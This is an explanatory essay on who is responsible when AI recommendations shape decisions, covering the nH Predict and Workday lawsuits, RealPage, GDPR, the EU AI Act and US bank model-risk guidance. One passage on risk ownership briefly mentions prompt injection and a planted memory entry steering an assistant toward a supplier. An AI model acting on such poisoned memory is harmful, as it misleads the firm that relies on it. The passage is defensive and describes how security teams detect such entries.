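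If a manager is penalized more for overriding an AI assistant than for following it, she can have a financial reason to choose the riskier option. Suppose, using invented figures, that she loses $1,000 of her bonus if a supplier fails after she followed the assistant's advice, and $5,000 if a supplier fails after she overrode it. She thinks Arden, the recommended supplier, has a 20% chance of failing, and Brandt a 10% chance. Her expected loss is 0.2 × $1,000 = $200 if she chooses Arden and 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 if she chooses Brandt. Arden is therefore better for her bonus, although she thinks it is twice as likely to fail. Brandt's risk would have to be below 4% for overriding the assistant to give her the lower expected loss.

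*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), by contrast, reports that workers relied less on AI when an HR manager could see how much they used it, because they expected lower scores. When workers themselves evaluated 20 profiles that varied in accuracy and AI use, accuracy mattered most. But adopting three more AI recommendations lowered a profile's score by 1.08 points, more than one wrong answer did. Because they showed less reliance on AI, some profiles ranked above others that were 10 percentage points more accurate.

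These findings may be compatible. Someone judging a colleague's ability may see AI use as a sign of weakness, while a manager judging one decision may see an override as an unnecessary risk. A reviewer often faces both judgements and may not know which one her boss is making. If so, her safest course is to follow the AI and not mention it, which would leave the firm with no record of how much the AI's advice influenced her decision.

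Firms can change these incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual way of setting up AI-assisted decisions pushes even perfectly rational people to rely on AI too much. In an experiment with 180 participants, paying people for deciding independently significantly reduced this overreliance. But a firm that pays for independence will also pay for some bad overrides, so it would need to check whether the overrides are sound.

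### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer, is accused of punishing disagreement with an algorithm on a much larger scale. The algorithm, nH Predict, came from its subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The estates of two patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns private plans within Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

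The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care, and that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions. They claim that employees had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. They also allege a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten patients who appeal a denial win, although only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

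Even if those figures are right, they don't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. Out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would have tested the other 9,980, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures do suggest that appeals would uncover very few of the wrong denials.

UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use the tool, nH Predict, to make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide that helps it inform care providers and families about what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

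In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The court could compare what the company did with its plan documents, which described coverage decisions as the work of clinical staff and physicians. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy. The case then moved into discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, without any finding that the algorithm made the decisions or that it was wrong 90% of the time.

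A doctor may have signed every denial, as the company's position implies, and the prediction may still have determined the outcome, as the plaintiffs claim. Records of how often employees departed from nH Predict, and of what happened to them afterwards, would show the prediction's influence better than the signatures do. If the allegation about discipline is true, the penalty that Kremer and colleagues saw in a laboratory also exists in a business where the consequences fall on patients.

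### Four answers to one bad contract

One common rule is that the approver always answers for the loss, in this case $600,000 of failed bearings. The rule ensures that there is always someone to question, and expecting questions gives the approver a reason to read carefully. But the manager couldn't have weighed a condition she never saw. If the firm punishes her anyway, the next manager may demand every source file for every contract, or may just make sure she can always show she followed the assistant. Neither reaction would stop the next analyst from cutting a condition.

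A second view holds the firm responsible whatever the approver did. This suits the manufacturer's customers, who need their broken pumps repaired regardless of who shortened the memo. The firm chose the assistant, set the manager's workload and expected to profit from both, and it can pay for repairs when she can't. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case likewise sued the insurer rather than the employees who applied the tool's predictions. But holding the firm responsible doesn't establish who inside it must explain why the template had no room for conditions, and if no particular person has to explain the problem, it may not get fixed.

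The manufacturer might want the vendor to share the loss. Vendors see faults across many customers and can correct them for everyone at once, so there is a good case for making vendors pay when their product misleads people. In this example, however, the vendor has a strong defence because the assistant's memo stated the condition correctly. That defence would be much weaker if the assistant had invented the certificate, or if its own summary feature had deleted the condition.

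Hydari and Muzaffar argue that responsibility tends not to shift when an output is expensive to verify or when contracts and professional rules make it hard to transfer. Both conditions may apply here, because someone has to match a certificate to a factory, and the manufacturer can't send customer complaints to a software company. If the contract caps compensation at a year's fees, say $30,000, the manufacturer still bears $570,000 of the $600,000 loss. Courts may not always protect vendors so well, since a US court has allowed a discrimination claim against the hiring-software company Workday to proceed.

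The remaining answer is that people should be responsible to the extent that they could check and refuse what the AI proposed. Hill cites recent work by Korzyński and colleagues, who argue that accountable decision-makers need enough knowledge, authority, resources and practical control to question, revise or suspend an AI-supported process. On this view, the analyst answers for cutting the condition, and the configuring team answers for the template that encouraged the cut. The manager answers for not opening the certificate if she had the time and access. If she had to approve 40 contracts that day, much of her responsibility moves to whoever set that workload.

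People also have to answer for arrangements they had the power to change, including the ones that kept them uninformed. Otherwise, an executive could escape responsibility by never asking for the full memo and then claiming that he had no power to check it. The board, for example, can find out whether anyone checks Arden's certificate, even though it can't check the certificate itself.

People who have the power to refuse a recommendation may also refuse the wrong ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm in bail decisions. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made override decisions no better than random. So even if a firm can fairly hold someone responsible for an override, it may be wrong to expect more overrides to improve its decisions.

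The firm should answer to outsiders, and responsibility inside it should fall on those who could check the AI's recommendation and refuse it. Customers then have someone who can pay, and the firm has a reason to find out which of its people could have prevented the loss. If the vendor caused the fault, the firm can try to recover money from it afterwards. The manager who signed is less to blame than she might appear, but she still bears some of the blame because she could have asked which factory the certificate covered.

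### Who owns the risk inside the firm?

Firms that accept this still have to decide which department manages the risk. The chief information security officer, who runs the security team, is a tempting choice because prompt injection and memory poisoning sound like attacks on computers. Banks and some other firms could choose their model risk team, which validates models before use. Another option is the business line, here the purchasing department, which makes the decision and benefits from it. Many firms have also set up an AI committee that could take on the role.

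Each group has a plausible reason to decline responsibility. Security can point out that nobody broke into anything when the analyst shortened the memo. The model risk team may never have listed the assistant as a model, since someone bought it as office software. Purchasing managers can say that they don't understand how the assistant works. A committee can approve a policy for all of them, but its members usually approve different parts of it, so the problem of many hands recurs within the committee.

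A security team can be responsible for protecting the information that goes into a recommendation and for keeping evidence of where it came from. It can limit who may change supplier files and the assistant's standing instructions, check the assistant's memory for planted entries, and keep the original memo together with its sources. It can also investigate a suspicious recommendation and suspend the assistant if someone has tampered with it. These tasks match the team's skills, and nobody else in the firm is likely to do them.

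The security team can't be responsible for judging whether Arden is a good supplier. It doesn't know how much a late delivery costs the factory, so it wouldn't notice that the forecast counts late deliveries when the length of each delay matters more. It also doesn't control how many contracts the manager reviews in a day or what happens to her bonus when she disagrees with the assistant. If the firm makes the security chief answerable for bad advice in general, it creates another crumple zone, with the blame falling on someone who never saw the bids.

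The head of purchasing should own the decision and the conditions under which people make it, including workload and incentives. But a department under pressure to save money may prefer not to look closely at advice that saves money, so someone outside it has to test the forecasts and the assistant. A model risk team could do this, or in a smaller firm, an engineer who doesn't report to purchasing. The committee is most useful for settling disputes between these owners and making sure that every standing instruction has a named owner.

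Naming someone in a policy document doesn't prove that the person has any authority. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests checking override records, which can show whether anyone uses the power to disagree. If the head of purchasing hasn't rejected a recommendation in two years, she may have learned that refusing causes trouble, but someone would have to review the contracts she accepted to find out.

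Disputes over ownership matter most in practice when the security team wants to switch the assistant off. Suppose it finds a planted memory about Arden the day before a tender closes. Purchasing will lose time if it has to compare the bids by hand, and will be tempted to argue that the memory probably made no difference. The security team should be able to suspend the assistant without purchasing's permission, but purchasing should decide whether to extend the tender or choose a supplier without the assistant.

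## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

A firm can decide who is responsible for an AI recommendation, but courts and regulators don't have to accept its choice. A vendor that sells scores or rankings will usually argue that its customers make the decisions, and a customer can usually name an employee who approved each one. Whether either argument succeeds depends on the law, because some laws apply only when a system has in effect made the decision, while others apply once it has influenced one.

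Most of these laws protect individuals, such as job applicants and borrowers. Few of them cover the pump manufacturer's choice between Arden, Brandt and Corvo, because it concerns a deal between companies. Many more laws would apply if the manufacturer used the same assistant to choose which engineer to hire.

### Heavy reliance on a score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment, makes it much riskier for a firm to have an employee sign every decision so that it can claim none are "solely" automated.

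SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them to people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose its data on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU court whether calculating a score could already count as a decision.

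Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the EU court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it was undisputedly profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. On the third, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low. The EU court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

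Nothing a loan officer at the bank did could make SCHUFA's calculation less automated. On this reasoning, the officer's actions matter mainly as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score.

The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If the score were only preparation for a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

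The *SCHUFA* judgment did not ban credit scores. An automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The EU court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German legislation did so.

It also left "draws strongly" undefined, and a legal commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what the phrase means in practice. Suppose two banks each refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. At one, clerks read the score and click "refuse". At the other, loan officers study each applicant's income and debts, and usually reach the same conclusion as the score. Only the first bank clearly relied on the score. The second would need records of what its officers looked at to prove that they assessed the applicants themselves.

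### Meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules came fully into force on February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A manager's approval of a ranked shortlist therefore needs closer examination when the ranking largely determined the outcome.

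The consequences of failing the test are milder in the UK than in the EU. A UK firm can generally automate significant decisions about people if it provides these safeguards: it must tell them about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. Tighter restrictions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A firm whose reviewers merely click "approve" hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it has if it used those clicks as a reason not to offer the safeguards.

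The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report with the law firm Shoosmiths on public-sector decisions, advises that human review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent.

Under a different part of the same Act, which covers the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A reject button that nobody ever presses would probably count as such an opportunity. Parliament chose different words for businesses, which suggests that their reviewers must actually do something rather than just have the opportunity.

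It's less clear how the UK test applies to a separate scoring company like SCHUFA. If a UK court treated the score itself as the decision, a loan officer's later involvement wouldn't count as human involvement in that decision. If the court looked only at the lender's final answer, a careful officer's involvement could make the whole process count as human decision-making. UK courts can consider the *SCHUFA* judgment but aren't bound by it.

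California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover systems that replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A firm avoids the rules if a person is sufficiently involved, which requires three things of the reviewer:

- knowing how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
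- analysing the output together with any other relevant information
- having the authority to make or change the decision

A firm covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the technology, answer their questions about how it was used, and in many cases let them opt out. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but firms that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with these requirements.

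The second requirement is the hardest for a busy firm to meet. A manager may understand a ranking and have full authority to reject it, but if she never opened an application, she hasn't analysed other relevant information. A reviewer who meets all three requirements can adopt every recommendation without bringing the firm under the rules. Adopting them all is reasonable if the recommendations are good, though a regulator may find it hard to distinguish from automation bias.

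In September 2026 California also adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer accused of breaking such a rule will naturally reply that a manager signed the dismissal, so the dispute will probably depend on what the manager did before signing.

### Material influence on the outcome

How carefully a person reviews a recommendation matters less under the EU's AI Act, which regulates many systems according to the use their makers intend. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, deciding on promotions or dismissals, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance, but not choosing a bearing supplier.

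Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do at least one of four limited tasks:

| Exempt task | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming files into CVs, references and certificates |
| Improving finished human work | Correcting the grammar of an interviewer's report |
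| Detecting patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Showing that one interviewer scores applicants far lower than colleagues do |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating an applicant's certificates |

A system that profiles individuals can't use the exemption. A tool that uses applicants' personal data to evaluate and rank them would therefore count as high-risk, even if a manager reads every application and often disagrees with the ranking. Under the UK and Californian tests, by contrast, the manager's careful review could take the decision outside the rules.

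The provider makes this classification before selling the system, and must document its reasons if it claims the exemption. But if a firm repurposes a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, Article 25 can make the firm the legal provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties. Managers who use ChatGPT to screen CVs are unlikely to know this.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of their own automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions.

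Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. The Greek teachers described earlier could see the marked answers and still left much of a wrong score in place. A provider could display a warning on every screen without showing that it helps reviewers catch more errors. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a firm that relied only on warnings would be taking a risk.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers have to inform workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. The duty to give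 reviewers authority and support would help the manager who approves 40 contracts a day, but it doesn't apply to her because her decisions aren't about people.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so an employer or lender can already break EU law by relying too heavily on a score.

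Colorado also regulates AI systems according to their influence on decisions. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, meaning that their output assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. The state delayed that Act until June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It mainly requires notices, explanations of adverse outcomes and an opportunity for human review, and it drops the original Act's broad duty of care.

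Ranking or scoring people can be enough to materially influence a decision, so a Colorado employer can't avoid the law just by having a manager approve the list. The law doesn't cover trivial or clerical uses, such as formatting a document.

### Can a vendor be liable as the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes two of the rejections in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). One employer turned him down less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another rejected him for a role whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract job he was already doing there.

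Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that the federal laws against employment discrimination didn't cover it because it only sells software. Those laws apply to employers but define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether a software company could be an agent.

In July 2024 Lin allowed the case to continue on this theory. Employers can't escape discrimination law by delegating hiring, and Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's customers delegated theirs to Workday. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lin rejected Workday's argument that its software only applied the employers' criteria. If Mobley's allegations were true, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the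 claims of intentional discrimination. Like the early ruling in the nH Predict lawsuit, this one took the plaintiff's allegations as true, so it doesn't establish that Workday's tools rejected anyone.

The surviving federal claims concern disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group much more than another. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that Workday intended this result. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs, and a tool shortlists 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The women's selection rate is 7% and the men's is 10%, a ratio of 0.7. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in race and sex cases, though it isn't conclusive. An employer can also defend a practice that is related to the job and necessary for the business.

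In this example, even a fair manager who interviews everyone on the shortlist would leave the disparity in place, because she never sees the other 930 women. To find the disparity, the firm has to compare the people the tool left out with those it selected.

#### Does it matter how closely employers followed the tool?

The lender's strong reliance on the score was essential to the *SCHUFA* judgment. In *Mobley*, Lin has so far treated such reliance as less important. On May 16, 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age-discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she saw the critical question as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on these applicants. She thought they could prove this with common evidence, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave the recommendations.

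More than 15,000 people have since joined the lawsuit. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes based on race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The plaintiffs are challenging three features: one compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for new vacancies. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that recruiters make the decisions,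 so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. This objection may be more damaging than the claim that humans decide. An applicant the tool never assessed can't have lost a job because of its recommendation, even if the tool is biased. Employers' records of which features they used for which jobs could settle many of these questions.

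According to Workday, the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't, so a rejection isn't evidence that AI caused it. But most applications end in rejection or silence, so the comparison can't show that the tools are fair. A better test would compare how often similar applicants from different groups advance for similar jobs, with and without the tools. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

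Workday denies discrimination. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it says its tools don't make hiring decisions, consider only job qualifications, and undergo rigorous testing.

#### Where the case stands

Lin will hear arguments about both groups on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, Workday wants the members' claims dismissed in a way that leaves them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone or was in fact its customers' agent.

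The age claim could also fail on a separate legal question. Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but their decisions don't bind Lin, and she disagreed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page reports that she refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2026. A higher court could still reject the claim after the case ends, even if the evidence shows that the software disadvantaged older applicants.

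California law may give the plaintiffs a more direct claim against Workday. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026, which let claims under the state's employment-discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Lin replied that under a 2023 decision by California's Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. A vendor might therefore be liable in California without proof that a particular customer broke the law.

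Federal agencies are unlikely to bring similar cases now. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal employment commission to stop using the disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights law. However, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, points out that private plaintiffs are still using it. An employer that treats the order as permission to stop testing its tools could still face a lawsuit like Mobley's.

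### Competitors who share an adviser

Competitors can break the law by using the same adviser, even if every manager reviews its recommendations carefully. RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that landlords who should have been competing gave it confidential data, such as the rents on signed leases, and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them.

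Landlords could reject RealPage's recommendations, as the company has stressed in its defence. It has said that landlords accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. The authorities replied that the software made accepting easier than refusing. According to their complaint, landlords could turn on automatic acceptance, while property managers who wanted a different rent had to justify it, and RealPage's pricing advisers encouraged them to follow the software.

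But the main legal problem would remain without this pressure. US competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree on a starting price can violate this law even if they later charge something else. Suppose landlords would normally charge $1,500 for similar apartments, and the software recommends $1,600 to all of them. Each manager rejects the figure as too high and charges $1,570. The override rate is 100%, but tenants still pay $70 a month more than they otherwise would.

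In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement. It leaves landlords free to use recommendations but changes how the software produces them:

| Part of the software or service | Settlement term |
|---|---|
| Setting current rents | No confidential data from competing landlords |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old, and can't come from active leases |
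| Local pricing | No models of geographic effects below the level of a state |
| Features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices | RealPage has to remove or redesign them |
| Market surveys | RealPage has to stop collecting confidential data through them |
| Supervision | A court-appointed monitor |

RealPage did not admit wrongdoing or agree to pay a fine. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million in total, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager. The landlords denied wrongdoing, so these settlements leave open whether the shared recommendations were illegal.

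Another case, *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), suggests where the limit may lie. A federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The hotels didn't have to follow its recommendations, and the plaintiffs weren't claiming that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The court reasoned that competitors don't restrain trade merely by separately buying the same product. Being free to reject the recommendations helped the hotels, but it probably wouldn't have been enough if they had been sharing confidential data through the vendor.

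Since January 1, 2026, California has prohibited coercing anyone into adopting a price recommended by an algorithm that competitors share. A vendor therefore takes a considerable risk if it threatens to cut off customers who depart from its recommended prices. Offering an optional forecast based on public data is much safer.

Human review doesn't protect against the problem in the RealPage litigation. A property manager can judge whether $1,600 suits a particular apartment but can't tell from the figure whose data produced it. The firm has to ask the vendor about this before buying the software. The pump manufacturer should do the same if it ever buys a tool that recommends prices for its pumps, particularly if its rivals are already the vendor's customers.

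### Can directors rely on an AI's advice?

Directors can't investigate everything themselves, and the law in many places lets them rely on others. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law matters most in the United States, because so many large companies are incorporated in Delaware. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and committees. They can also rely in good faith on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

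An AI assistant fits this wording badly because it isn't obviously a person and has no professional qualification that directors could check. The vendor could arguably be the relevant person, since companies can count as persons in Delaware law. But the vendor of a general-purpose assistant hasn't studied the merger or factory the board is considering, and it probably warns customers in its terms to verify the output.

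A board has a much better argument for legal protection if the chief financial officer uses AI to draft a memo, checks it, and presents it as her own. The directors are then relying on an officer, as the statute allows. The argument weakens if they know she only forwarded what the AI wrote. Lawyers could also argue that a saved AI answer is a company record, but that would be a strange result, because any unreliable answer could then gain legal protection just by being saved in the company's files.

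Delaware's courts haven't settled these questions, but their decisions about human advisers offer some guidance. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive. They hadn't seen the merger agreement or any study of the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect them because the statute requires reliance to be in good faith, not blind. A board that approves an AI's one-page summary without asking how it reached its valuation would be in a similar position.

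*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) describes how shareholders can challenge directors who say they relied on an expert. For example, shareholders can try to show that the directors didn't rely on the advice, didn't believe in good faith that it was sound, or had no reasonable basis for thinking the expert was competent. They can also try to show that the company chose the expert carelessly, or that the board missed something so obvious that no advice could excuse it. Several of these arguments apply readily to AI systems. A company that never tested its assistant on financial questions would struggle to show that it chose the assistant with care, and directors who knew the assistant had invented references would find it hard to claim that they trusted its later ones.

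Losing this protection doesn't automatically make directors liable. Delaware courts usually defer to informed business decisions made in good faith, even bad ones, and most large companies have used their charters to shield directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. The uncertainty therefore concerns one defence among several. Until a court decides, a board can reduce the risk by having a qualified officer or outside expert verify the AI's work and take responsibility for it. (Section 141(e) covers only directors, so it wouldn't help the purchasing manager in the bearings example.)

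### One shortlist, approved in a minute

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's tool to rank 200 job applicants from their CVs. The tool shows a manager the top ten. She approves the list in one minute without opening an application, and the software rejects the other 190 without her reviewing them. The table gives the likely result under each test, assuming that the relevant law covers the employer and that its rules already apply.

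| Test | What matters most | Likely result for the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | How strongly the employer relied on the ranking | Probably an automated decision for the 190, though the judgment concerned credit rather than hiring |
| UK *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Meaningful human involvement | Probably solely automated, so the employer owes applicants the safeguards |
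| EU AI Act, from December 2, 2027 | The tool's intended use, and whether it profiles people | High-risk, however carefully the manager reviews the list |
| California's privacy rules | Whether the reviewer understood the output, analysed other information and had authority | Probably covered, because she looked at nothing except the ranking |
| California's September 2026 law | Whether AI alone made a firing decision | Not covered, because this is hiring |
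| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027 | Material influence on the decision | Probably covered, because the ranking determined whom she saw |
| US discrimination law, as in *Mobley* | Disparate impact, and whether the vendor performed a hiring function for the employer | Her approval wouldn't cure a disparate impact; the vendor's liability is unsettled |
| US competition law, as in the RealPage litigation | Agreements or shared confidential data among competitors | No obvious problem, unless rival employers use the tool to coordinate, for example on pay |
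| Delaware section 141(e) | Directors' good-faith reliance on a competent person | No protection for the manager, because she isn't a director |

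## What do supervisors and standards bodies ask of firms?

Most of the laws that protect job applicants and individual borrowers don't apply when a bank lends to the pump manufacturer, because the borrower is a company. Supervisors still care how the bank made the decision, because bad loans to any kind of borrower can ruin a bank. Banks used statistical credit scores decades before chatbots could answer questions about loans, and their supervisors came to expect model risk management, which means listing, validating, monitoring and controlling models whose errors could cause losses.

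### What SR 11-7 asked for

In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance usually known as SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Credit scoring fits this definition even though it only informs a decision.

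SR 11-7 attributed model risk to errors in models and to the use of sound models for purposes their developers didn't intend. Supervisors expected banks to keep a list of their models, have someone independent of the developers validate them, and review each one at least once a year. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

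Validating a model is different from asking a manager to approve each recommendation. By comparing thousands of old scores with what happened to the loans, a validator can find out whether the model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, which a loan officer can't tell from one applicant's score of 640.

### What replaced it in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, and the OCC and the FDIC issued the same text. The guidance keeps effective challenge but narrows the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default from past loans is therefore a model, but a rule that refuses anyone who went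 bankrupt in the last two years probably isn't, even though it can reject just as many applicants.

The agencies no longer set a fixed schedule for reviews. A bank should decide how closely to examine a model based on the model's inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. Materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list it, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

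Validation has three parts. The first is checking conceptual soundness, which means examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For a small-business credit model, a validator might ask why the developers left out loans from 2020. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gave 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expected 80 defaults, but 130 borrowers defaulted. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 9:

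√(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8

If defaults were independent, an excess of 50 would be far too large to be luck. But many businesses fail together in a recession, so the validator has to work out whether the model or the economy explains the gap. The third part, ongoing monitoring, helps because it tracks whether customers, products or markets have changed since the bank built the model.

In lending, outcomes analysis covers only the loans a bank made, so a model that is too harsh on some group can look accurate for years.

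Banks usually validate a model before using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also suggest assessing the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods, because one mistake could affect several of them.

#### Models bought from a vendor

The agencies recommend that a bank validate any model it buys, internally or through an outside party, even if it never sees the code or training data. The bank should also learn what it can about the model's design and development data, monitor its performance, and document any changes the bank makes to suit its own business.

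Outcomes analysis is particularly useful for bought models because a firm can do it without knowing how the vendor's model works. In the *SCHUFA* case, lenders didn't know how the agency had calculated its scores, but a lender could still compare them with its own repayment records. This would show whether the scores predicted defaults, but not why a refused applicant's score was low.

#### Does a bank have to follow it?

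A bank doesn't have to follow SR 26-2. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

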